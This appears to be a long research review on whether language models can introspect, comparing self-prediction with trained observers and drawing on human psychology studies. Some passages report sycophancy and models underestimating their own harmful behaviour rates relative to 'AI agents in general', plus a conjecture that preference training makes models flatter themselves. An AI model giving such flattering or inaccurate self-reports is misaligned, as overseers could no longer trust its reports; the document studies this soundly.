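Finetuning slightly changes how the target answers, so the researchers trained the observer on the answers the target gave after its own finetuning. This gave the observer a small advantage, because both models would have to predict those answers. But the questions asked the observer about "your" response when they meant another model's, which might have confused it. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o predict GPT-4 with questions that referred to "another model" instead. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%,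 while GPT-4 predicted itself correctly 48.6% of the time.

### The commonest-answer baseline

Binder and colleagues compare each score with the score from always guessing the target's most common answer. For the model that usually continued number sequences with an even number, this means always guessing "even". They calculate this baseline separately for each target, dataset and type of question, because some questions are much easier to guess than others.

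This baseline is fairly hard to beat because the researchers take the most common answer from the test prompts themselves. Neither the target nor the observer has trained on those datasets, so neither has seen which answer is most common there. But the baseline predicts the same answer for every prompt, so it can't distinguish between prompts, just as someone who predicts five gym visits for everybody can't tell who goes most.

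### Who predicted better?

These are the percentages of correct predictions on the unseen datasets:

| Target | Predicting itself, before training | Predicting itself, after training | Trained observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. They refused about half of the hypothetical questions or answered them in the wrong form, and the researchers counted these responses as errors. Some of the improvement after training therefore came from learning to give a valid answer rather than from self-knowledge.

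The comparison with the observer avoids this problem, because both models had the same training. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted itself 13 points better than Llama 70B did. If one model had simply been better at this kind of question, it should have won both comparisons.

GPT-3.5 was the exception. It reached 37.3% after training, but its self-advantage was only 0.8 points, and it had none on new prompts from the datasets used in training.

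The observers might have needed more examples, so the researchers varied the number for GPT-4o predicting Llama 70B. Accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, then stopped improving. GPT-4o reached about 35% with the full training set in these runs, compared with 31.8% in the main result, so the self-advantage is closer to 13 points, which is still large. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such a gap could come from other differences between the two models.

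### Predicting how often

A model repeatedly asked to name an animal might answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. A well-calibrated model, asked repeatedly to predict that letter, would give "a" and "e" in the same proportions.

Binder and colleagues tested this with 1,000 prompts, sampling each model's answers and predictions 20 times per prompt. They sorted the possible answers into *B* groups according to how often the target really gave them. In each group they compared the average actual frequency, *p*, with the average predicted frequency, *q*, and then averaged the differences:

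mean absolute deviation = (1/*B*) × Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The table gives the deviations in percentage points, where lower is better. "Among options" means predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be one of two named letters, and "ethical stance" means predicting whether the model would pick, say, the more short-sighted option.

| Question | GPT-4o predicting itself | Llama 70B predicting GPT-4o | Llama 70B predicting itself | GPT-4o predicting Llama 70B |
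|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 6.2 | 22.7 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Second character | 12.5 | 20.9 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| Ethical stance | 6.9 | 42.4 | 25.3 | 19.5 |
| Among options | 11.9 | 18.0 | 12.9 | 17.0 |

The training data contained only the target's most likely answer to each prompt, not how likely it was, so the good calibration is hard to explain as memory of the training examples. Calibration wasn't good in every case, however. Llama 70B was worse than the observer at predicting its own ethical stance, and no better than it had been before training.

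### Changing the target's behavior

A model that had memorized facts about itself would keep reporting them after its behavior changed. To check for this, the researchers finetuned the GPT-4o that had trained on its own answers again, this time on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were direct answers to prompts, with no questions about hypothetical behavior. The second finetuning also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its answers to those.

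Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. The gap was widest for ethical stance, at 76% and 24%. These add up to 100% because the question was yes-or-no and the researchers tested only prompts on which the answer had changed. GPT-4 gave similar results. Llama 70B's results were weaker, and on the multiple-choice questions its predictions matched its old behavior 69.6% of the time.

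Carlson, Zoh and colleagues used the same approach with people. They shifted participants' social preferences and found that their self-reports changed to match. In both cases, an out-of-date belief about oneself can't explain the result. But the experiment with GPT-4o had no observer. Binder and colleagues think another model finetuned on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way. That is plausible, but an observer given those answers might still have predicted some of the change.

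When the researchers used many more than 1,000 answers to change the models' behavior, the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the target predicts itself by *self-simulation*, internally working out what it would answer and then the property of that answer, before writing anything. Asked about the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first arrive at "Fuji" and then at "u".

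If so, predictions should get worse for later parts of an answer, because the model has to simulate more text to reach them. Accuracy after training did fall in this way:

| Part of the answer | GPT-4o predicting itself | Llama 70B predicting itself |
|---|---|---|
| First character | 58.4% | 63.7% |
| Second character | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| Third character | 38.7% | 30.0% |
| First word | 61.6% | 67.3% |
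| Second word | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| Third word | 8.6% | 6.1% |

By the third word, GPT-4o's predictions of its own output were no better than the baseline. Longer outputs were harder still, and most models couldn't beat the baseline when asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an explanation, or whether a film review would be positive. The decline supports self-simulation, but later words may also be harder to predict by any method because a text can continue in more ways.

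One commenter on the researchers' post found the scores surprisingly low for a model that could "just run the query". The researchers replied that models do much better when asked only to reproduce their answer. Even GPT-3.5 can do that fairly well, but it has trouble extracting a property of that answer. Its near-tie with the observers may therefore reflect that difficulty more than a lack of access to its own answer.

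Other commenters doubted that self-simulation counts as introspection. They suggested that finetuning may just teach a model to read "What would be the second letter of your response?" as "What is the second letter of the next country?" The target would then have an advantage because it tends to give the same answer twice. One of the researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" might not matter, but said that the model still has to take the extra step from the country to the letter. They also argued that even simulation can teach a model about itself. A person can learn about her values by imagining a runaway trolley and noticing whether she would pull the lever, and a model that simulates its answer to a pricing question could learn whether it tends to favor profit.

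The disagreement is partly about what introspection requires. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation, in which a model monitors the process that produces its answer. Self-simulation can provide privileged access without this monitoring. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes models' success at predicting themselves to the concepts they have learned, and says these results do not demonstrate that models are aware of their own processing. Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between content and process would support much the same conclusion, since a model can arrive at "Fuji" without access to how it did so.

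### Where self-prediction fell short

The target doesn't always predict its own behavior better than the other model does. According to *Would this change your answer?*, Binder and colleagues found no privileged access on questions about how hints affect a model's answers.

Learning to predict simple properties also didn't help models with harder questions about themselves. Some of these concerned *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to think. After this training, GPT-4o was no better at detecting whether a user's opinion had swayed it, whether it would back down when asked "Are you sure?", or whether its answer to a question would be correct. It scored between 50% and 55% on these yes-or-no questions. Its overall score on a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation also barely changed. It improved from 26% to 41% on one part of that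 test, but that part involved predicting its own output, which is close to what it had practiced.

### What the test assumes

To treat a self-advantage as evidence of privileged access, Binder and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- Examples of the target's behavior can stand in for its full training data. The definition gives the observer all of that data, but in the experiment it gets only the finetuning examples.
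- The observer is able enough to learn from those examples. The definition calls for a stronger model, and the researchers instead ran the comparison in both directions between models of broadly similar ability.
- The questions are about behavior that is hard to work out from the training data, unlike the second digit of 9 × 4.
- The target's answer in a separate conversation is a stable criterion. OpenAI's models sometimes answer the same prompt differently even at the least random setting, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. The researchers sampled answers repeatedly to allow for this.

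## Does a model's advantage over the observer depend on what is asked?

People judge their own anxiety better than their friends do, but they may be worse than their friends at judging how clever they are with words. A language model could likewise have an advantage over the observer on some questions but not others. The original two-model test showed a sign of this, since models beat the observer at predicting the second letter of their answers but not at saying how hints affected them.

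Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover many more kinds of question. They differ in their models, observers and scoring, so comparing whether a gap appears makes more sense than comparing its size. Most of the tests with a trained observer used small models, with about eight billion parameters, and may provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### What happens inside the network

As a model processes text, each of its layers calculates long lists of numbers, called *activations*. These don't appear in anything the model writes, so one might expect the model's advantage over the observer to be largest on questions about them.

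Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, finetuned models to answer three kinds of question. The first concerned *features*, patterns in the activations that occur with a particular kind of input, such as names of cities. The researchers inserted the pattern into the explaining model's input as though it were a word, and asked what kind of text produces it. Another language model scored how well the answer matched an existing description of the feature.

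For the second kind, the researchers took an activation from the target model's processing of "Rome is the capital of" and put it into its processing of "Paris is the capital of". The explaining model had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. For the third kind, the researchers used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explaining model had to predict how the target's answer would change without the hint.

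| Question | Target | Target explaining itself | Other model explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces this feature? | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen) |
| What would swapping an activation do? | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama) |
| What would swapping an activation do? | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 (Qwen) |
| What would removing the hint do? | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama) |
| What would removing the hint do? | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 (Qwen) |

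The first score is the average match out of 100, and the others are percentages of completely correct answers. The target scored higher than the observer every time, though not necessarily for the same reason.

For questions about features, the observer had to interpret a pattern from a different network, so Qwen and a much larger 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed an extra component to translate it. The larger Llama scored 63.9 when it had to learn the translation along with the task, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the component to line up the two models' activations. Part of the target's advantage is that it doesn't need this translation. A slightly older version of the target, whose activations are nearly the same, scored 77.0, so this kind of access isn't exclusive to the target.

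Translation doesn't explain the result for swapped activations. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen to predict a swap's effect on itself without seeing the activation, and it was still right 59.9% of the time, more often than Llama was with the activation. Qwen could probably work out what it would normally answer, which is the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues proposed.

Self-simulation may also account for some of the advantage on hints. To be completely correct, the explaining model had to name the answer the target would give without the hint, and a target explaining itself can find that answer by answering the question again. The researchers separately scored whether the models could tell that the answer would change. On that measure, Llama's lead over Qwen in explaining Llama fell from 7 points to 3, and Qwen's lead in explaining itself fell from 25 to 16. So at least Qwen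 kept some of its advantage when it didn't have to name the answer.

The criterion is weakest for the features, because the existing descriptions came from an automated procedure. The researchers examined 100 of the target's descriptions that had scored zero and found that only about 27 were outright errors by the target. In about 44 cases, the existing description was vague or wrong.

### Would an edit change the behavior?

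*Would this change your answer?* studies influences found in real conversations instead of planted hints, which are an obvious thing to ask about. An AI agent read a model's responses, picked out something unexpected and edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma explained a short piece of code and, in 26 of 30 responses, misstated the range of numbers the code could produce. When the agent changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

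Each investigation produced claims that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were also plausible, because they came from ideas the agent had thought worth testing.

The researchers trained eight-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on 23,944 claims about themselves. They also trained a second copy of each on the same claims about the other model, then tested all four on more than a thousand new claims about each target. For both targets, the trained observer did as well as the target itself. All four models matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that read the conversation but had no training on the targets.

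This is hard to reconcile with the large self-advantage that Li and colleagues found on hints, using much the same pair of models. The researchers suggest that the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, the wider range of questions may require more training data, because both models have to learn the target's general habits before private information can help.

The hint test by Li and colleagues also differs in that the explaining model saw the question and the hint but not the target's answer. Here, both models could read what the target had written and only had to answer yes or no. That gives the observer more evidence and leaves the target less to gain from working out its own answer.

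Qwen's predictions didn't improve in a further run where the researchers kept its ordinary behavior almost fixed during training. This is some evidence against the possibility that training had changed the target so much that the record no longer described it.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) collected nine kinds of question that they could check against behavior. Some are about edits, such as whether an edit would change the model's answer, how likely it is to do so, and which of three edits is most likely to. Others are about how often the model's response would contain a certain feature, or whether the model would answer a question correctly. The score is the improvement over a simple rule that uses only the target's overall pattern, much like the most-common-answer baseline.

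Even capable models made odd mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote five versions of code to find the largest number in a list, and two used an explicit loop. When the researchers also asked for variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", after words programmers use to write loops, all five versions used one. Asked whether this request would make a difference, the model said no, reasoning that the names didn't require a loop.

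That answer is sensible, and a stranger might well have given it. The case resembles that of the shoppers who denied that the position of a pair of stockings had affected their choice. The answer shows a failure of self-prediction, but no observer was asked the same question, so we don't know whether one would have done better.

Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to flip an answer, then compared them with each other. They found that models did not consistently predict their own behavior better than other models did. Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, though a self-advantage appeared when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They conclude that a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. This comparison used models trained on only one of the nine kinds of question,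 so it can't show whether the advantage varies by kind.

### Predicting words, choices and prompts

Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items, does allow a comparison between kinds of question. It comes from Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, who gave models four tasks:

- Predict a particular word of your answer, such as the second, without writing the answer first.
- Predict which side you would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length.
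- Read a text you wrote and pick out which of several similar prompts produced it.
- Write clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of you can guess it.

The observers were other models, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, that had not been trained on the target's behavior. On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (*p* = .021, meaning that with no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty).

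The published scores suggest that the advantage varied by task. They include a row labeled "Self Introspection" as well as a row for each of ten models. The labels leave some doubt about what the rows contain, but the likeliest reading is that the first is the average score of models predicting themselves and the others show how each model did as a predictor in general. On that reading:

| Task | Models on themselves | Average of the ten models |
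|---|---|---|
| Predicting a word | 54.6% | 52.3% |
| Predicting a choice after reasoning | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Recognizing the prompt | 39.1% | 43.4% |
| Guessing from clues | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The targets did better than the observer on the two tasks about what they would do next, but worse on the two where they had to work back from a finished text. The clue task provides little evidence either way, because nearly every model scored above 90%. The gaps are also small, and without a significance test for each task, we shouldn't rely on them much.

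The dilemma task is the most interesting, because a model can't succeed just by giving its first reaction as its prediction. GPT-5.2's prediction of the choice it would make after reasoning was closer to that choice than its immediate answer was. Still, the model may know how its reasoning usually shifts its views, and a trained observer could learn that too. Naphade and colleagues didn't train one, so their results are weaker evidence of privileged access than a win over a trained observer would be.

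### The attribute-weight task

People choosing homes could report fairly accurately how much they had cared about each attribute. *Self-Interpretability* adapts that task for language models. The researchers first gave the models new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute, such as size or ceiling height.

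They then finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The models saw which option the character picked but never the weights. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make new choices for the characters and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated .84 and .87 with the characters' random weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

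| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reported with fitted weights | .54 | .50 |
| After training on examples of accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Same model without the new preferences | .10 | −.01 |

Training also improved the models' reports of preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. When the models chose on behalf of new characters, such as Jean Valjean picking a cereal, the correlation between reported and fitted weights was higher after training, rising from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in the smaller model.

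The models' figures after training look close to the .80 that people reached in one of the studies of homes, but the two are only loosely comparable. The human figure averages correlations calculated separately for each person over nine attributes, while each of the main model figures pools 500 weights across 100 kinds of choice. People could also score well by reporting ordinary tastes, which the models could not do because their weights were random. On the other hand, nobody trained the people to report accurately.

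Some of the human studies had observers, but the machine version did not. It only compared the models with themselves before they learned the new preferences. That comparison shows that common sense can't explain the accurate reports, but it doesn't show that another model with the same evidence would have done worse. The researchers say they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

In this design, it is hard to say what would count as an observer. The target was finetuned on Macbeth's choices and then reports Macbeth's weights, which is roughly what a trained observer of Macbeth would do. A second model finetuned on the same choices would learn much the same preferences and might report them equally well.

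There are two ways around this. One is to use preferences the models already had, training a second model on the target's cereal choices and then asking it for the target's weights. The other is to use the target's mistakes. The models didn't learn the random weights perfectly, so a target with privileged access should be able to report where its weights differ from the ones it was meant to learn. An observer trained on the original choices would have no evidence of those differences.

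### Personality ratings without a behavioral criterion

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) borrowed the method of asking friends and relatives. They had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with instructions describing its level on the five broad personality traits. A character low in extraversion, for instance, might be told that it was timid and silent. Each character then talked with 15 observers, also played by GPT-4o, in the roles of friends, family and coworkers. Afterwards the character and the observers filled in the same 50-item questionnaire about the character.

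The researchers compared the ratings with the assigned personality, and in a smaller sample with the impressions of human raters who had read the conversations. These are the correlations for four of the traits:

| Trait | Self-report with assigned level | Observers with assigned level | Self-report with human raters | Observers with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
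| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

Whether the self-reports or the observers are more accurate here depends on the criterion, as it often did in research on people. The self-reports match the assigned personality much better than the observers' ratings do, but the character can read its instructions and the observers can't, and repeating instructions doesn't require introspection. When the criterion is the human raters' judgments, the observers mostly do better. But the raters had read the same kind of conversations, so this partly shows that people and GPT-4o form similar impressions from similar evidence.

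Neither criterion is an independent record of behavior. The study can show how far an assigned personality comes across in conversation, and it suggests that a model's questionnaire answers may follow its instructions more closely than its conduct does. Huang and Hadfi also found that averaging five to seven observers gave the most reliable ratings. These results don't show whether the character or the observers would better predict what the character does next. One could test this by counting how often characters that rate themselves as agreeable give way in an argument, using conversations that no rater has seen.

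### Does observability carry over?

Under Vazire's model, people should have an advantage in judging their own traits when those traits are hard for others to see. Others see mostly a language model's text, so the equivalent prediction is that a language model has an advantage on questions whose answers leave no trace in that text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents the case for privileged access similarly, as access to information that behavior alone doesn't reliably reveal. It also lists results that count against the idea, including one on temperature reports.

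Much of the evidence fits the view that it does. The targets did better than the observer on questions about the effects of swapped activations, which the text gave no clues about, and equally well on questions about edits when the observer could read the response. In Introspect-Bench, the targets seem to have done better on words they had yet to write and worse on texts that the observers could also read. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found that an observer sharing the target's weights detected misbehavior better than larger models trained on the same data.

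The results from Zeng and colleagues fit less well. Nobody could read the response to the edited prompt, yet the target had no consistent advantage. The personality ratings also differ from the human pattern. Observers found openness hard to judge, as expected for a trait partly about imagination, but not neuroticism. Unlike a person, a character told to be anxious can show it almost only in its writing, so the trait ends up in the text.

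So the transfer has only indirect support, because the studies that found an advantage differ from those that didn't in many ways besides what the observer could read. A direct test would change only what the observer can read and keep the models and questions the same. For example, researchers could run the hint test twice, once with the target's answer hidden from both models and once with it shown to both. If observability matters, the self-advantage should be larger when the answer is hidden. Ryle's view suggests a similar experiment.

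A model also can't always report something about itself that is hidden from others. Before training, Qwen was completely right about the effects of swapped activations only 5% of the time and about removed hints only 9% of the time. People, by contrast, can report that they are hungry without being trained on thousands of examples.

### Does training make models flatter themselves?

The other half of Vazire's model concerns traits that people care about having. Developers train language models towards answers that people prefer, and people may prefer a model that describes itself as fair, careful and hard to sway. If so, self-reports should be least accurate where the true answer is unflattering, and an observer with no stake in the answer should do better there. None of these studies tested this conjecture.

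Some results seem at first to offer support. When Li and colleagues asked an untrained Qwen whether removing a hint would change its answer, it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint had changed the answer in about two thirds of cases. This seems like a denial of outside influence, like that of the doctor who finds only medical reasons for her prescriptions.

But a Qwen model of the same size made the opposite mistake in *Would this change your answer?*. Before training, it predicted in at least 99% of cases that removing a hint would change its answer, whether or not this was true. A tendency to appear independent should have biased the answers in the same direction in both studies. The wording of the question and the form of the answer probably mattered more, so lopsided answers on one test aren't good evidence of flattery.

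Huang and Hadfi report that self-ratings were systematically biased on some traits, but this doesn't identify the cause. People often describe themselves flatteringly in writing, and a model could have learned to do the same from that text before anyone rewarded it for doing so.

Researchers could test the conjecture by finetuning a model to have pairs of habits that are equally strong and equally easy to see, one neutral, such as preferring even numbers, and one embarrassing, such as agreeing too readily with whoever is asking. They would then compare the model's reports with those of a trained observer. If only the embarrassing habit produced a deficit, they could repeat the test on a version of the model from before its training on human preferences. A deficit that appeared only after that training would be good evidence that rewarding pleasant answers had caused it.

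## How closely must the observer match the model it predicts?

A model can predict itself better than an observer does without having privileged access to itself, because the observer may have seen less of the model's behavior, been less capable, had less reason to answer accurately, or been a very different kind of model. A fair test therefore matches the observer to the target model in evidence, ability, incentive and resemblance. Resemblance is the hardest to match, because any other model will differ from the target in some way.

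### Evidence

Human observers may know only a small part of what the target knows. In the studies of homes and films, they saw all 100 choices but not the years the decider may have spent in cramped flats. Observers may also fail to use the information they are given. In *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences*, people predicted someone else's opinions of products. They took in feedback about that person's actual opinions but didn't use it, and those who knew the person well could be less accurate than those who didn't.

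Researchers can show the observer everything the target language model has read and written in a conversation. In a case that Aoki and colleagues describe, this was enough for a second model to infer the temperature setting as well as the target did. Researchers can also run the target on the same prompt hundreds of times and show the observer how often it gave each answer. They usually can't share the target's original training data, which is its closest equivalent to a person's past.

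In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models learn more from their own record than an observer does. They measured twelve models on nine evaluations, counting three models twice because they tested those both with and without step-by-step reasoning. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many exam subjects, and the model had to predict its rate for each one.

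When the models were given their own results from other subjects or situations, their predictions correlated .19 with their actual behavior, averaged across the evaluations. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside analyst given the same results, reached .28. The models also did no better with their own results than with another model's. This counts against the idea that a model is specially able to interpret its own past behavior.

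### Ability

The analyst may have won partly because it was more capable than the smaller targets. Human studies can limit this by drawing targets and observers from the same population and pairing them at random, so that neither group is more able on average. Language models vary far more in ability than people do, so Binder and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 70B each predict the other.

Another check is whether a model that predicts itself well also predicts other models well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Gemma's activations predicted its own success on factual questions slightly better than other models' activations did. But they were also usually the best outside source for predicting Qwen's and Llama's success, so they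 were probably more informative in general.

If the target predicts its own behavior better than an observer does, the result is more convincing when the observer is stronger. However, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares the target's method only with methods that need no more computation.

### Incentive

Paying people for accuracy, as researchers did with the observers in the choice studies, doesn't remove every bias. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that even large rewards don't seem to stop people from overestimating how many others share their views. Money also can't give the target and the observer the same stake in the answer. A student predicting her own exam score hopes for a good one, and the peers Helzer and Dunning studied were less prone to that optimism.

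Researchers can change whom a question is about and keep everything else the same. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would do something and how often "capable AI agents in general" would. On six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, the models gave rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than their rates for agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact test questions. On an exam, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

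This fits the conjecture that training on human preferences leads models to rate themselves too favorably, but the study didn't compare models before and after that training. The shift mainly affects level accuracy, since a model that lowers all its estimates can still correctly predict which situations are riskiest.

### Assuming that others are like oneself

People often predict what others think by starting from their own opinions. This can make sense, though psychologists, who call it *projection*, long treated it as a mistake. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) gives the example of four film actors, two popular with 70% of filmgoers and two with 30%. A filmgoer who knows nothing about other people's tastes might guess that the actors she likes are the popular ones.

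If her opinions of the four actors are unrelated to each other, she has a 65% chance of liking more of the popular actors than of the unpopular ones, in which case her guesses will correlate positively with the truth. The chance of a negative correlation is only 8%. In the remaining cases the correlation is zero, or undefined because she likes all four actors or none. Most people hold the majority view on most things, so someone who projects her own opinions onto others will usually be right more often than wrong.

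Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their spouse. He then calculated how much weight they should have given to their own attitudes. People already projected their own attitudes onto others a good deal, but 65% would have been more accurate if they had projected more. The share who projected too much was 63% when predicting the average consumer, 16% for fellow students and 24% for spouses. Projection works better when the target resembles the person predicting, and people had trouble finding and using other information about the target.

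People can still rely too much on their own answers when predicting other people's. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, then had them estimate how many people in general would agree. For all 40 statements, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The students also tended to overestimate support for their own answers. Warning them about this bias didn't reduce it, and neither did showing them the correct figure after every estimate.

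Projection matters for tests of self-knowledge because an observer who predicts the target's answers by giving his own will look perceptive if he happens to share the target's tastes. If he doesn't, the target may outperform him without introspecting. Matching observers to targets on demographics doesn't ensure that they share tastes, and it made almost no difference in the choice studies.

### Guessing the typical answer

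An observer can also be accurate about a person he has never met by knowing what most people are like. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed how to separate this from insight into the individual. In simplified form, the error in a prediction about someone is the sum of two parts:

prediction − truth = (predicted average − true average) + (predicted difference from average − true difference from average)

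Cronbach called success on the first part *stereotype accuracy* and success on the second *differential accuracy*. He also separated out differences in how people use a rating scale. In a small illustration, eight job candidates who had interviewed each other were good at judging which answers would be common in the group, and their correlations with the truth averaged above .7. They were much worse at judging how one person's answers differed from another's.

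Trying to describe someone as an individual can even make predictions worse. Suppose a judge knows the average on some trait, and his predictions correlate *r* with people's true scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and his predictions have one of *s*, his mean squared error is

error = 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*

When *r* is .4, a judge whose predictions vary as much as the true scores (*s* = 1) has an error of 1.2. A judge who predicts the average for everyone (*s* = 0) has an error of only 1, despite knowing nothing about individuals. The error is lowest, at .84, when the predictions vary less than the true scores (*s* = .4). Cronbach cites evidence that judges predict strangers more accurately when they describe a typical member of the stranger's group.

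Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, writes that research on the accuracy of personality judgments almost completely stopped after Cronbach published this critique in 1955. Funder thinks the research didn't need to stop, because researchers could have scored the components separately.

The same problem arises when people or models predict themselves. In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, giving the answer typical of its model family on 80 and the opposite answer on the other 20.

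| | Correct on the 80 typical answers | Correct on the 20 unusual answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target that knows some of its quirks | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Observer that always guesses the family's typical answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Target that assumes it is typical of its family | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Observer from another family that makes the same assumption about its own | 64 | 4 | 68 |

The totals in the top two rows don't show the target's self-knowledge. The target predicts an unusual answer 20 times and is right on 10, when random guessing would get about 4. But the other 10 predictions are wrong, so its total only ties with the observer's.

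The bottom two rows involve no self-knowledge about quirks, yet the target outscores the observer by 12 points. The two model families' typical answers differ on 20 of the questions, and the observer guesses wrong on most of those. The target would have predicted any similar model in its own family equally well.

Blandfort and Pawar found something like this in real models. They showed models the exact questions from each evaluation and asked for predictions:

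| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the target's behavior |
|---|---|
| Target asked about itself | .24 |
| Target asked about AI agents in general | .28 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves | .35 |
| Average of how other models really behaved | .53 |

The models' self-predictions also fitted other models' behavior (.25) almost as well as their own (.27), so the models mostly seem to have described a typical AI system. The frontier models in the study showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller models, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

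The tests varied greatly in how much there was to know about an individual model. On the exam, models found the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. On some tests of how models follow policies when working as agents, the figure was about 97%. A failure to show self-knowledge therefore means more on those tests than on the exam, where it means little. Self-predictions did add some predictive information beyond the average behavior of other models, with a partial correlation of .12. This could reflect a small amount of self-knowledge or a better reading of the questions.

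### Twenty-one models and their near twins

If a model predicts itself better than an observer does only because the observer isn't similar enough to it, that self-advantage is a *similarity confound*. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald estimated how large an advantage similarity alone would produce, then looked for any advantage beyond that.

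They tested 21 open models from four families, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and didn't finetune any of them. One experiment was about grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so the researchers could measure directly how strongly it preferred "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" to the same sentence with "is":

direct preference = log *P*(first sentence) − log *P*(second sentence)

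To get a self-report to compare with this criterion, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favored one answer over the other. They used eight wordings and swapped the options so that any bias toward answering "1" would cancel out.

The researchers then paired every model with itself and with every other model. For each pair, they measured the match between model A's answers and model B's direct preferences by correlating the two across the sentences. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own preferences better than those of even a very similar model.

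They measured similarity by correlating the two models' direct preferences. They also sorted the pairs by how the models were related. The closest relatives were *seed variants*, versions of one model that differ only in the random choices made during training, such as the order of the data. They then fitted this regression:

match(A, B) = *a* + *b* × similarity(A, B) + *c*

The number *b* measures how much the match improves with similarity. The number *c* depends on how the models are related and is set to zero when A and B are the same model. If models have privileged access, *c* should be negative for all other pairs, because another model's preferences would match A's answers less well than expected from its similarity to A.

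| How B is related to A | *c* for grammar | *c* for word prediction (four datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0 | 0 |
| Seed variant | .004 | .012 to .020 |
| Same model before or after training to follow instructions | .020 | .002 to .015 |
| Same family | .052 | .048 to .065 |
| None of these | .050 | .048 to .089 |

None of the values is negative. The grammar equation gives a match of .135 for a model paired with itself and .137 for a seed variant with similarity .98. Similarity did matter, with a *b* of .10 for grammar and between .40 and .83 for word prediction.

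In the word-prediction experiment, models had to report which of two words better continued a text. Two of the four datasets consisted of nonsense sentences and random strings of words. These had no right answer, so a model's reports and preferences couldn't agree merely because both were correct. For a similar reason, the main grammar analysis used only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

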